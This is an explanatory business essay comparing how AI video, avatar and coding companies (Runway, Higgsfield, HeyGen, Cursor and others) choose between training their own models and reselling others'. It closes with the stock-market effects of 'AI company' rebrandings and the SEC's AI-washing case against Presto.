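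OpenAI gave up video clips and moved the Sora team to world simulation research for robotics, while Runway kept both clips and research. What else each company could do with its chips helps explain the difference. Runway rents its computing and, unlike OpenAI, has no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users that needs the same chips. A clip that earns slightly more than the market rent of a chip is therefore profitable for Runway, but OpenAI would get more value from using that chip for its chatbot.

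Sora also shows that a large audience for one product may not carry over to another. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, but they came to it with questions and work to do. The Sora app had to compete for viewers with TikTok and Instagram, which already had both the viewers and the creators.

### Kling, Seedance and Veo inside larger companies

Kuaishou, which developed Kling in-house, already had such an audience. The Hong Kong-listed company runs a Chinese short-video app that about 416 million people used on an average day in the third quarter of 2025. Kuaishou reported that Kling brought in more than 300 million yuan (about $42 million) that quarter, less than 1% of the group's revenue of roughly 35.6 billion yuan.

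Kuaishou reported that Kling took in more than $20 million in December 2025, or $240 million annualised, which is two and a half times Sacra's estimate for Runway at the same date. Sacra estimates that Runway reached $200 million only in August 2026. Kling's lead suggests that application makers are not the only companies that can earn money from AI video, since Kling is sold both as an application and as a model inside other companies' products.

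Outsiders can't tell whether ByteDance's Seedance or Google's Veo makes money, because ByteDance is private and Google's parent, Alphabet, does not report Veo's revenue separately. The models may not need to make money themselves if they support other products. Google bundles Veo into Gemini, according to Sacra's comparison of Runway and OpenAI, so video generation can help sell a subscription that people also buy for other reasons. ByteDance puts Seedance into its video editor CapCut, and clips made there may end up on TikTok, where ByteDance can show advertisements next to them.

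A parent company can also supply training data. Google confirmed in 2025 that it had trained models, including Veo 3, on some YouTube videos. Runway reportedly scraped YouTube videos to train Gen-3. The two companies may have trained on similar footage, but Google has it on its own servers, along with titles, captions and viewing records. Kuaishou and ByteDance have comparable archives of short videos. These archives are hard to copy, even if everyone knows how to train the models.

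It doesn't remove the legal risk, however. In February 2026 Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter after users of Seedance 2.0 produced clips with its characters. Runway offers its business customers unlimited cover against copyright claims, and Holcombe says this extends to other companies' models. An advertiser that wants to use Seedance may therefore prefer to buy it from Runway, which then takes on liability for a model whose training it did not control.

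Customers' own footage matters in a similar way. Holcombe describes companies that worry about uploading footage of unreleased products and campaigns to a provider that might train on it. Runway promises not to. Google and ByteDance can make the same promise, but they also sell advertising and run media platforms, so some customers may trust it more from a company that does neither.

The parent's third contribution is computing power. Google can move its chips between Veo, search and its cloud customers, while Runway has to rent chips at market prices from suppliers including the cloud company CoreWeave. Because Google owns its chips, it doesn't pay another company's profit margin and can plan years ahead. Each clip still has a cost, since Google could rent the chips to somebody else.

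With these advantages, the large platforms could give video generation away inside products that people already have. 钛媒体 considers this the most serious threat to Runway, but argues that Runway's reaching $200 million without a platform as its parent weakens the idea that bundling always wins. This is partly right, but Runway also sells Veo, Kling and Seedance, so some of the $200 million reflects the quality of the platforms' models. The platforms also haven't yet tried to cut off Runway's access to those models. A company that has already paid to train a model gains from every extra sale, even one through a competitor, as long as it has spare chips.

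### When training a video model pays

The alternative to training a model is to buy clips wholesale from a company that has one. Suppose a video company pays a supplier 70 cents for each clip that it resells. With a model of its own, it would spend 40 cents on computing. (These figures are invented.) Its own model saves 30 cents per clip, so if training costs $60 million a year, it needs to make 200 million clips a year, or about 550,000 a day, to break even. In symbols, training pays when

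N × (w − c) + R > F

where N is the number of clips made with the company's own model, w is the wholesale price of a rival's clip, c is the cost of making one, F is the yearly cost of training, and R is what the model earns in other markets. With $30 million a year from other markets, the company in the example would need only 100 million clips.

For OpenAI, c has to include what the chips could have earned elsewhere. On the rough figures above, c was about $2.70 per clip, well over any wholesale price a developer would pay, so the term in brackets is negative and each further clip makes the result worse. Only a large R could have justified Sora, but OpenAI could pursue robotics without the app. Kuaishou and ByteDance also have other uses for their chips, but they earn something when people watch a clip on their apps, and those earnings belong in R.

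Cheaper rival models reduce w, which helps Runway's clip-reselling business but hurts its model-training business, since each clip made in-house saves less. Better rival models please customers and therefore reduce N. If Holcombe is right that models are converging, w and N will both keep falling, and Runway's research will depend more and more on R.

| Model | Other uses for its maker's chips | Main routes to customers | Earnings beyond the clip |
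|---|---|---|---|
| Runway's Gen-4.5 | Few, since Runway rents what it needs | Subscriptions, business sales, Adobe | Model licences, robotics, games |
| OpenAI's Sora | ChatGPT and coding agents | A new app | Robotics research, with no product yet |
| Kuaishou's Kling | Recommendations and advertising | Its own service, resellers | Videos for Kuaishou's viewers and advertisers |
| ByteDance's Seedance | Recommendations, advertising, chatbots | CapCut, resellers | Videos for TikTok and its Chinese equivalent |
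| Google's Veo | Search, Gemini, cloud customers | Gemini, YouTube, Google's cloud | Subscriptions, advertising |

Licensing is the nearest of Runway's other markets. Runway gives the parameters of its closed models to customers that want to hold a model themselves, and they run and retrain it on their own computers. Holcombe lists studios with valuable characters, government bodies that can't send data outside, and companies whose volume makes a specialised model cheaper. The customer pays for the computing, so each licence earns money without using Runway's chips. A company that only resells Seedance can't offer anything comparable because it doesn't have the parameters. Holcombe describes the demand as "smaller but increasingly vocal", so licensing is probably not yet a large part of Runway's revenue.

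Robotics is a bigger and less certain prospect. A robot's policy is the program that chooses its next movement, and testing a policy on real machines is slow and expensive. Germanidis explains in *Why Runway is eyeing the robotics industry for future revenue growth* that it is also very hard to repeat a physical situation exactly and change one thing. With a world model, a developer can have the robot try two different movements from the same starting scene and watch a generated video of each result. Germanidis does not expect simulation to replace real training. The test also depends on how accurate the model's physics is, because if a generated cup slides when a real one would tip over, the developer may approve a policy that breaks cups.

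In autumn 2026 Runway introduced Praxis-1, a model that controls robots directly. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) explains that it learns mainly from third-person videos, not from sessions in which a person steers a robot remotely. Each of those sessions has to be recorded, whereas huge numbers of videos of people picking things up already exist, so a company that has spent years training on video has a head start. Runway made Praxis-1 open-weight, so it may earn less from the model itself than from robot makers who come to use its simulation tools. One early partner is Standard Bots, whose annualised revenue Sacra put at only $24 million in 2025.

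Runway is adding staff for this work. In September it took on the team of Kinetix, a Paris company that had spent six years studying how bodies move. In Runway's announcement, Germanidis called robotics "one of the biggest applications of world models". Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) proposes another use, training AI agents to operate software on generated screens. When JDN asked whether the company was spreading itself too widely, Germanidis agreed that the risk was real and said that Runway was concentrating on robotics and games for now and leaving the life sciences for later. Google, which has Genie, can afford to pursue all of these uses at once.

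Investors evidently believe in the second market. World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026, and in September it agreed to sell itself to the chipmaker AMD for $8.2 billion, according to Sacra. That is more than Runway's valuation, though World Labs has no comparable business in video clips. AMD's investment arm had also invested in Runway in February. The World Labs sale suggests that a model can be worth a great deal before it has many customers, but the buyer had chips to sell, and World Labs gave up its independence.

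## Companies that start from the application, in video and other fields

Higgsfield sells many of the same kinds of clips as Runway, but it has no comparable research programme and puts most of its effort into what surrounds the models. Investors valued the two companies almost equally in their last completed funding rounds, although Higgsfield had several times Runway's revenue. By December Higgsfield was close to raising more money at a valuation of about $15 billion, according to *AI video startup Higgsfield nears a $15bn valuation, Bloomberg reports* (Stanciuc, 2026).

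### What Higgsfield adds to other companies' models

Higgsfield began with its own model, which its chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, described to SaaStr as "open source plus plus plus", presumably meaning an open-weight model with further training. SaaStr is a media company whose fund owns a stake in Higgsfield. Within weeks of the launch in spring 2025, Higgsfield saw that a new video model was coming out almost every week and concluded that no lab would be best at every kind of job. It added other companies' models alongside its own, and Mashrabov now considers relying on one model early on a mistake.

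Customers can buy most of these models elsewhere, so Higgsfield has to make them easier to use. Mashrabov thinks tens of millions of people want to make and sell videos, but only hundreds of thousands will ever learn to write good prompts. Higgsfield's presets write most of the prompt for customers, who upload a picture and choose a camera movement, such as a crash zoom, from a menu. In Asplund's interview *Alex Mashrabov, CEO of Higgsfield, on orchestrating AI video models*, Mashrabov said the software also writes prompts and selects models automatically, and that Higgsfield trains some models further for particular uses.

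Other Higgsfield tools cover more of an advertiser's work. In Marketing Studio, the user picks an advertising template, pastes the address of a product page and compares several finished versions, according to Sacra's *Higgsfield*. Another tool warns agencies when a video resembles a known character, celebrity or logo. In Higgsfield's own test, it caught 86.6% of such videos and wrongly flagged 13.3% of harmless ones. Supercomputer, an agent that Higgsfield launched in May 2026, can send finished advertisements straight to Meta and other advertising networks.

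Higgsfield's film *Hell Grind* shows how much a team's working method can add to a model. A 15-person team made the 95-minute film mainly with Seedance 2.0, then published its working files, which TMTPost describes. Video models don't retain earlier shots, so a character's face or coat can change from one shot to the next. The team gave each character three reference pictures and approved them only if the character was recognisable in all ten test generations, which used different poses and light. It also banned words such as "sad" from its instructions and described muscle movements instead, such as a jaw clenching and relaxing. One action scene in the middle of the film took 4,000 to 5,000 generations, while some late scenes took 20 or fewer. The team says it had its full set of rules only near the end, which may explain some of the drop, though the late scenes may also have been simpler.

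SiliconANGLE's *Higgsfield raises $400M at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026) lists image, video and audio models of Higgsfield's own, including Soul 2.0, which makes photorealistic fashion pictures. TMTPost's statement that the company trains no models is therefore too strong. But Higgsfield's main film-making tool runs on Seedance 2.5, and Mashrabov told Asplund that the company's aim was very different from "building the best model in the world".

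### How large the revenue is, and who pays it

Higgsfield's annualised revenue was $200 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Higgsfield raises $80M on $1.3B valuation to scale AI video platform* (2026). In August, Higgsfield (2026) announced annualised revenue of $700 million, and Sacra estimates $1.35 billion for the end of October.

Mashrabov calculates the run rate fairly strictly. He adds a twelfth of the annual subscriptions, the month's other subscriptions and the last four weeks of extra credits, then multiplies by 12. He leaves out credits Higgsfield gave away. But any run rate is well above the past year's revenue when a company is growing this fast. Annualised revenue was about $20 million in August 2025, $100 million in November, $200 million at the end of the year and $500 million in June. Drawing straight lines between those points gives roughly $300 million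 of actual revenue over the twelve months to August 2026, less than half of the $700 million run rate.

The revenue has also become easier to lose. Sacra reports that subscriptions fell from more than 90% of the total to just over 60%, as customers spent more on extra credits. An agency that buys credits for each campaign can take its next one to a competitor without abandoning an annual plan it has already paid for.

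Sources differ somewhat on who Higgsfield's customers are. SaaStr reports that agencies bring in about 70% of revenue and were important from early on. The Next Web's *Higgsfield raised $400mn at $5.4bn, four times its January valuation* (2026) puts business customers at less than a quarter of revenue in January and more than half by August. Small agencies and freelancers may have bought individual plans, which would explain the difference. Most customers seem to use the clips commercially. In January, social media marketers accounted for 85% of use, and four-fifths of them were delivering paid work.

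These customers compare Higgsfield's price with the cost of a film crew. Mashrabov told Asplund that AI could cut the cost of a minute of advertising from about $100,000 to $500. As a seller, he has reason to pick a flattering example, but the average customer spends only about $1,000 a year, so skipping one day of filming could save enough to cover the subscription.

### How much goes to the model owners

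Higgsfield has not published the share of its revenue that it pays for models. SaaStr says the workflows Higgsfield has built on other companies' models, which account for about 40% of use, are more profitable than its basic business of reselling those models at a markup. TMTPost reports that Higgsfield sells access to models close to cost to attract customers and makes its money on the workflows.

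Some invented margins show what this could mean. Suppose plain access brings in 60 cents of each dollar and 90% of that goes to suppliers, while workflows bring in 40 cents and half of that goes to suppliers. The total is

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74

so Higgsfield would keep 26 cents. If suppliers took 70% of the first part and 30% of the second, it would keep 46 cents. At $700 million a year, the difference is $140 million.

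Higgsfield says it has reached cash-flow break-even, but that doesn't narrow this range much. It had only about 150 staff in mid-2026. If each cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $60 million, or less than 9% of the August run rate. Higgsfield could pay most of its revenue to suppliers and still cover its wages, though marketing would cost extra. Annual subscriptions also bring in cash before Higgsfield has to pay to generate the customer's clips.

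ByteDance seems to have done very well out of the arrangement. Chinese press reports cited by TMTPost put the gross margin on Seedance at 70% or 90%, and Hsiao (2026), in *Meta enters AI visual race*, also gives 90%. At 70%, a clip that ByteDance sells for $1 costs it 30 cents to make, before the cost of training. A commodity would not earn margins that high. A founder of a video application told 黄 and 樊 (2026), in *Seedance宇宙，和它的裂痕*, that users had no reason to come to the platform without Seedance. Customers had almost no bargaining power in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*.

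Their position improved over the summer. On 31 July the Chinese company MiniMax released its video model H3 with open weights, after potential customers had told its sales staff that another closed model would struggle to compete. TMTPost puts H3's price at about a twelfth of Seedance 2.5's. Within a month fal.ai, which hosts models for developers, had adapted H3 to make a five-second clip in less than three seconds. Most aggregators still gave Seedance the most prominent place and used it for difficult jobs. By mid-September ByteDance had begun to cut prices, although TMTPost also links the cuts to a weaker market for AI-made short dramas.

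ByteDance also competes with Higgsfield directly. It sells clips through its own service, Dreamina, and its advertising tool Pippit turns product links into videos much as Marketing Studio does. At a cost of 30 cents per clip, ByteDance could sell to the public for 80 cents and still make 50 cents. A reseller that paid $1 for the same clip would lose 20 cents by matching the price. But ByteDance makes 70 cents on each wholesale sale, so it has little reason to undercut Higgsfield while Higgsfield brings it customers it would not otherwise reach. Its incentives would change if Higgsfield started steering those customers to Kling or H3.

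For now, Higgsfield and ByteDance cooperate closely. A fast version of Seedance 2.0 is available only on Higgsfield, through what Higgsfield calls an official partnership. This gives Higgsfield a model that Runway can't offer, but ByteDance controls it.

Losing a supplier does not appear to have hurt Higgsfield so far. Sacra's *$100M/year Pinterest for AI video* included Sora in Higgsfield's 2025 catalogue, but Sora is missing from the video models that Sacra lists for late 2026. In the months after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Higgsfield's annualised revenue rose from about $300 million to $500 million. That is a mild test, since many customers probably already preferred Seedance 2.0, which had arrived in February and would be a much more serious loss.

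### HeyGen's narrow models

HeyGen, based in Los Angeles, also started from an application but trains its own core models. It makes speaking avatars, videos of a person delivering a script the customer types. HeyGen's Avatar V model learns a person's face, expressions and gestures from a 15-second recording. A company can then update a training course by editing the text, or publish it in another language without bringing the presenter back. In *HeyGen Doubles to $200M ARR in Eight Months* (Xu, 2026), the company's chief executive reported annualised revenue above $200 million in June, or about $2.70 for every dollar of equity raised, which implies that HeyGen has raised about $74 million in total.

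HeyGen builds its own avatar and voice models and the systems that run them. Xu argues that a model made for one job can be more realistic over a long video than a general video model, at a fraction of the cost. This is plausible, because an avatar model has to keep one face steady and match the lips to the words, often in front of a plain background. It doesn't have to generate a galloping horse or a collapsing building. Mistakes are also easier to find when every video has the same purpose.

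A company needs fewer sales to recover a smaller training cost. In the earlier example, a training bill of $60 million a year required 200 million clips, so a narrow model that cost $6 million would need 20 million. HeyGen's users have made more than 118 million videos since it started, so a company of its size could reach 20 million without becoming very large.

HeyGen shows that a company can start from the application and still own its most important model, though its models may not be why it succeeded. Xu also credits a small team and customers who recommend the product, and the figures come from a company announcement. General video models can now generate speech with matching lips too. If they become able to keep a person consistent for half an hour, HeyGen's specialised model will lose much of its advantage.

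### Comparing Runway, Higgsfield and HeyGen

The table shows each company's announced annualised revenue and its valuation at its last completed funding round with a published price. Sacra lists funding rounds for Higgsfield totalling $538 million: $8 million in 2024, $50 million in 2025, and $80 million and $400 million in 2026.

| | Runway | Higgsfield | HeyGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Its own, plus other companies' | Mostly other companies', plus some of its own | Its own, for avatars and voices |
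| Annualised revenue | $200 million, September 2026 | $700 million, August 2026 | $200 million, June 2026 |
| Money raised | about $860 million | $538 million | about $74 million |
| Revenue per dollar raised | about $0.23 | about $1.30 | about $2.70 |
| Valuation | $5.3 billion, February 2026 | $5.4 billion, August 2026 | None recent |
| Valuation divided by revenue | about 26 | about 8 | – |

By these figures, the application-first companies have earned far more for each dollar invested in them, and investors have paid far more for each dollar of Runway's revenue than for each dollar of theirs. Both differences are real, but the ratios overstate their precision.

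Revenue per dollar raised drops abruptly whenever a company raises money. Higgsfield could hardly have spent its new $400 million on the day it announced the round. Without that round, it had raised $138 million and had about $5.10 of annualised revenue per dollar raised, nearly twice HeyGen's figure. If the funding reported in December closes, the latest round will exceed $1.5 billion, and Higgsfield's figure will be about 80 cents, well below HeyGen's, even using its much higher October revenue.

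The valuation ratios also differ in timing. Runway's divides its February valuation by its September revenue, and is half the 53 that Sacra calculated for the time of the deal. Higgsfield's uses figures from the same month, and would be about 11 at the $15 billion valuation under discussion in December.

Payments to suppliers could account for much of the remaining gap. If 70% of Higgsfield's $700 million went to suppliers, it would keep $210 million, and $5.4 billion is about 26 times that, the same multiple as Runway's. The comparison is not quite fair, because Runway also rents chips and resells other companies' models. But investors know that a dollar of revenue from a model a company owns can be worth several dollars from a model it rents.

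The money also paid for different things. Much of Runway's went into world models, which had produced little revenue by 2026 but may produce a lot later. A ratio based on today's revenue includes the cost of that research but not its possible returns. A drug company would look just as weak by this measure a year before its first medicine went on sale.

Finally, Higgsfield and HeyGen are in the table because they succeeded. Anyone can sign up for the same models, and many companies have tried something similar. SaaStr calls Higgsfield's method "more copyable than it looks". OpenArt, which also combines many models with tools for consistent characters, has raised about $35 million, and companies that raised less and then closed wouldn't appear in any comparison. An investor in 2024 couldn't have known which start-ups would succeed, so the average of the winners doesn't show what that investor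 could have expected.

### When the supplier builds the same product

Coding is a harder test for application-first companies because the laboratories that supply their models also sell coding agents as one of their main products. Cursor began as an improved version of Microsoft's open-source code editor and relied heavily on Anthropic's models. In *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, 鲍 reports one employee's estimate that Cursor accounted for about 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in the early days. The two companies needed each other, and employees called the relationship "weird".

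Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, its executives privately assured Cursor that it was more of a research project than a major commercial product. A year later Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's, and developers were announcing on social media that they had cancelled Cursor for it. Cursor's gross margins had also been negative for long periods, meaning that it spent more on serving its customers than they paid. Cursor can't win a price war against Anthropic, its supplier, because it has to pay Anthropic's selling price for the model, while Anthropic can lower the price of Claude Code towards the cost of running it.

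On 5 January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told an urgent all-staff meeting that the company had to build its own models. Its Composer models started from Kimi, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor says more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May, was its own, and developers liked the low price and fast answers. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* repeats a description of the planned Composer 3 as a model trained from scratch, without Kimi, and in the same size class as Claude Opus and GPT-5.5.

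Training at that scale takes more computing power than Cursor could easily afford, and SpaceX had the chips. In April SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and it completed the purchase on 14 August. The Decoder reports that SpaceX wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding and had lost dozens of AI engineers. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expected that Cursor would depend less on suppliers and have more control over its margins if it had a strong model of its own. Cursor would also no longer have to follow its direct competitors' release schedules.

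Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the two companies had planned their first joint model for July, to compete with the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early result of the partnership. Musk had already said that Grok improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor's data. Records of how programmers accept, reject and correct an AI's work are hard for a laboratory to obtain without a popular product. While renting models from other companies, Cursor had therefore built up data that a model maker needed.

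Cursor lost another supplier because of the purchase. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* reports that OpenAI announced it would end its contract to provide Cursor with models, citing a lack of trust and alleged breaches of contract by other companies that Musk owned. Customers who had come to Cursor for a choice of models would have fewer to choose from.

Windsurf, another code editor, had a similar experience in 2025. Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company. The sale fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and Cognition bought what remained. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Windsurf's annualised revenue at $82 million that July. In both cases the supplier withdrew when a rival laboratory had bought the customer or was about to. An application company that no laboratory owns has a better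 chance of buying from all of them, so its independence benefits its customers as well as its founders.

Cognition has stayed independent. It sells Devin, an agent that does programming tasks with little supervision. Cognition (2026) announced on 25 September that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Sacra had put it at $492 million in April, so revenue doubled in about five months despite competition from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Cognition uses other companies' models as well as its own. In 2025 it rebuilt Devin around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a few weeks later it released SWE-1.5, a coding model it had trained further from an open-weight base. If Anthropic raises its prices, Cognition can use its own models for some work, though they are hardly a replacement for the best closed models.

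Cognition has grown fast, but The Information has also reported that it is burning a lot of cash. Cursor had reportedly raised $3.38 billion and had annualised revenue of about $2.7 billion by mid-2026. That is 80 cents of revenue per dollar raised, less than Higgsfield had in August. SpaceX still paid about 22 times revenue for Cursor. Starting from an application does not by itself make a company cheap to build, and a buyer that needs the customers, staff and data may pay a price usually associated with a research laboratory.

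### Character.AI and the limits of a large audience

Character.AI moved in the opposite direction, from building its own general models towards using other companies' models. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021. They trained large language models and let people chat with invented characters, many of which users had created. The service attracted millions of users, and in 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion.

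In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired both founders and part of the research team. The Wall Street Journal reported a price of about $2.7 billion. The remaining company said it would make more use of outside models. It still had a popular application, but much less of the research capacity that had produced it. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction, according to Character.AI's announcement.

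Lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors are one obvious cause. They brought legal costs and possible damages, and they must have discouraged investors and buyers. They also led Character.AI to stop offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025. A video company that loses a copyright case can block a character and carry on, but Character.AI had to restrict the long, intimate conversations that many users came for.

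But the lawsuits can't be why Character.AI gave up competing in large models, because its Google deal came in August 2024 and the first lawsuit over a user's death followed in October. The company was already paying to train models for an audience that mostly chatted for free. Each hour of conversation used more computing power but didn't replace anything the user would otherwise have paid for. This strategy probably left Character.AI too weak to survive a serious legal crisis such as these lawsuits, and it might have struggled even without them. A company with Higgsfield's revenue might have survived the same claims.

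Google paid more than 80 times as much for a licence and a group of researchers as the winning bidder offered for the application two years later. This also counts against the view that value always moves from models to applications. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because lawsuits lowered the application's price and rivalry among laboratories for famous researchers raised what Google paid. Still, in this case people who knew how to build models were worth far more than millions of users who brought liabilities and little revenue.

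### When starting from the application has worked

Application companies have benefited more from customers who earn money from the output than from a large audience. Higgsfield's first product, a phone app for making videos from selfies, reached a million users in two months but didn't keep them. The company had spent most of its early money on consumers before it turned to advertisers and agencies. It had the same founders and similar technology both times, so the change of customer is a likely reason it did better the second time. Cursor and Cognition also sell to people whose working time is expensive, whereas Character.AI and the Sora app mainly offered entertainment.

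An application company also needs suppliers that compete with one another. Higgsfield could manage without Sora after losing it because it still had Seedance, Kling and Veo, and H3 gave buyers an alternative when Seedance was expensive. Cursor depended far more on one laboratory and had much more trouble when that laboratory became a rival. Higgsfield's competitors can buy from the same suppliers, so to keep its customers it also needs things that don't come with the model, such as an agency's saved characters, shared projects and connections to advertising networks. Mashrabov told Asplund that laboratories can improve their models about once a quarter, while Higgsfield can change its product every day.

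In coding and avatars, the stronger companies have added their own models. HeyGen could do this cheaply because its task is narrow, and Cursor and Cognition could because they were able to start from open-weight models published by other companies. "Application-first" therefore describes how a company starts more than what it does later. A business can pay to use other companies' models while it learns what customers want, then train its own for the work it does most often, provided it has enough money and can do so before its supplier turns against it.

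Higgsfield has not yet had to try the same with video. It grew in a year when ByteDance wanted foreign customers, and by the end of June about half of Seedance 2.0's use came from outside China. If ByteDance learns to reach American agencies through CapCut and Pippit, Higgsfield will face competition from its own supplier, roughly as Cursor did in 2025. It would then need to build its own video model on H3 or another open-weight model, as Cursor built Composer on Kimi.

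## What the name "AI company" does for investors, customers and the law

If Higgsfield built a video model on H3, journalists would have a better reason to call it an AI company, even if its customers saw no difference in their clips. Valenzuela expects the term "AI company" to stop meaning anything, yet his company, Runway, now describes itself much as an AI laboratory would. The term has at least four meanings, and universal use of AI would affect each differently.

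| What "AI company" can mean | A firm that fits | A firm that doesn't | If every firm used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses AI | KPMG | A bakery that has never tried it | Would fit every firm |
| Its product couldn't exist without AI | Higgsfield | KPMG | Would probably fit more and more firms |
| It trains AI models | HeyGen | A host of other companies' open-weight models | No change |
| It earns its money by selling access to models | A host of other companies' open-weight models | HeyGen | No change |

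If AI became as common as electricity, "a firm that uses AI" would be the only definition of "AI company" to lose its meaning altogether. "A firm whose product couldn't exist without AI" would still exclude some firms, but people might stop finding that definition useful, just as they don't call a television maker an electricity company even though televisions need electricity.

The last two meanings would still identify suppliers, as "power company" does, but not always the same ones. HeyGen trains models but sells finished videos, while many hosts on OpenRouter sell access to models they had no part in training.

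### What ".com" was worth

Valenzuela compared "AI company" to "internet company", a name whose effect on share prices economists have measured using event studies. These studies calculate a share's abnormal return, which is its return around an announcement minus the return otherwise expected. If the expected return over ten days was 5% and a renamed company's shares rose 79%, the abnormal return was 74%.

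*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that shares in companies that took internet-related ".com" names gained an average of 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and did not drift back down afterwards. The sample had 95 firms from 1998 and 1999, almost all of them traded outside the major exchanges, according to *Name changes as a bubble symptom* (Lamont, 2026). Companies with little involvement in the internet gained about as much as those with a lot. If investors had been responding to new business plans, the companies with real internet businesses should have gained more.

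The internet crash of 2000 reversed the effect. Companies largely stopped adding ".com" to their names, and many removed it. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005) studied the firms that removed it in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn*. Rau, one of the researchers, reports in a summary in *Name Changes* that these firms' shares had an abnormal return of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. The sixty-day window leaves more room for unrelated news than the ten-day one, and a company that drops ".com" may also be changing its business.

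Even so, the history doesn't fit the idea that ".com" simply lost its meaning, because removing a meaningless name shouldn't raise the share price. The name seems to have gone from an advantage to a liability before it became uninformative. The same could happen to "AI company" if AI shares crashed, and a firm might then drop the name because investors saw it as a bad sign.

### Companies that put AI in their names

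Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, found 33 companies on major American exchanges that had taken AI-themed names since 2023. Four did so in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in 2026 by late April. Most were tiny, and many had previously followed another trend. The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, and The Singing Machine Company, which made karaoke equipment, became Algorhythm Holdings.

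The most famous case is the shoe company Allbirds, which announced in April 2026 that it would become NewBird AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it had never sold an AI product and had no experience of running data centres. Its shares rose 582% in a day. The social media company Myseum, whose annual revenue Lamont gives as $550 (not $550,000), then added "AI" to its name, and its shares rose 129%.

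These jumps were exceptions, though they look like the ".com" effect. Lamont knows of no spectacular gains from a sample of the earlier AI name changes. Allbirds was already a household name, which may have helped. The sums were also small. The announcement raised Allbirds' value to $148 million, a gain of about $126 million. A 0.003% move in Nvidia's share price would have changed Nvidia's value by more than that.

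*AI Rebrands* (Farran, 2026) gives a broader count of companies that moved into AI, whether or not they changed their names. It reports that at least 28 American-listed companies had rebranded or turned towards AI since 2023. At their peaks, they were worth a combined $8.7 billion (106%) more than in the week before the move. By July 2026, more than half of that gain had disappeared, and seven of the companies were worth less than before the move.

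The 106% figure overstates the effect of the new identity because it measures each company's share price at its peak. A share that starts at $10, moves between $7 and $14 for a year and ends at $10 has a peak gain of 40%, but someone who held it all year earned nothing. The figure also includes any general rise in the market, which an event study would try to remove. Some of the companies also entered markets with real demand. Farran singles out former cryptocurrency miners such as Cipher Digital, which moved into AI infrastructure, where the demand comes from large cloud companies.

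### Which shares move with AI use

Investors can also judge a company by how its share price responds when people use more AI, whatever the company calls itself. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, did this with 380 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index, then estimated this equation for each American company over the latest 13 weeks:

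share return = α + β × AI index + γ × market return + error

The coefficient β is the company's AI exposure. If it is positive, the shares tended to do better than the market's movement would predict in weeks when AI use grew unusually fast. Each week the economists sorted the companies by exposure into five groups of about 680 and recorded each group's return the following week. On average, the most exposed group earned 0.44% more than a safe investment and the least exposed earned 0.16% less. The economists called the difference of 0.60 percentage points the AI premium. An earlier version of the study, *AI Premium*, put it at 0.64 percentage points.

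The premium extended beyond technology companies. Retail had the most positive exposure, while health and non-durable goods had the most negative. When the economists compared companies only within the same industry, the weekly difference was still 0.54 points. Investors therefore seem to distinguish between companies that would all be called ordinary users of AI. One retailer may use AI to cut costs while another loses customers to a competitor that does, and the name "AI company" wouldn't help an investor tell them apart.

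Exposure to the use of closed models was associated with a weekly difference of 0.52 points, compared with 0.23 for open-weight models. This fits the evidence that customers treat the two as different products, but it is weak evidence of which model makers will profit.

A premium of 0.60 points a week adds up to about 31 points a year before trading costs, though an investor would have had to rebuild the portfolio every week to earn it. There are good reasons to doubt it will last. The sample covers only two years, during which AI spread unusually fast, and each estimate of exposure uses only 13 observations. The premium fell to 0.29 points when small companies counted as much as large ones, and was no longer statistically significant after the economists adjusted for standard explanations of share returns. In developed markets outside the United States, the premium was about 0.10 points.

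The premium also doesn't mean that share prices had already absorbed everything about AI. If they had, extra risk would be the only reason to expect higher later returns from exposed companies. Borri and colleagues consider that explanation possible, but also suggest that investors kept revising their views of which companies AI would help, which would mean prices were still adjusting.

### False claims about AI

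Because investors pay for a connection with AI, some companies exaggerate it. Regulators call this AI washing. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, settled a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders.

The SEC found that Presto had presented the system as its own technology, although until September 2022 every unit in use ran on speech recognition that another company owned and operated. It also found that after Presto introduced its own version, the company claimed that the product eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders still needed human help. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

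Both claims concern differences that affect a company's profits. A company that rents its speech recognition has to pay the supplier and can lose access. A company that relies on people to correct the orders has to hire more of them as it grows. If a worker earning $12 an hour can handle 60 orders in that time, the labour costs 20 cents an order, however many restaurants sign up. Investors who thought software did the work would have expected each additional order to cost almost nothing.

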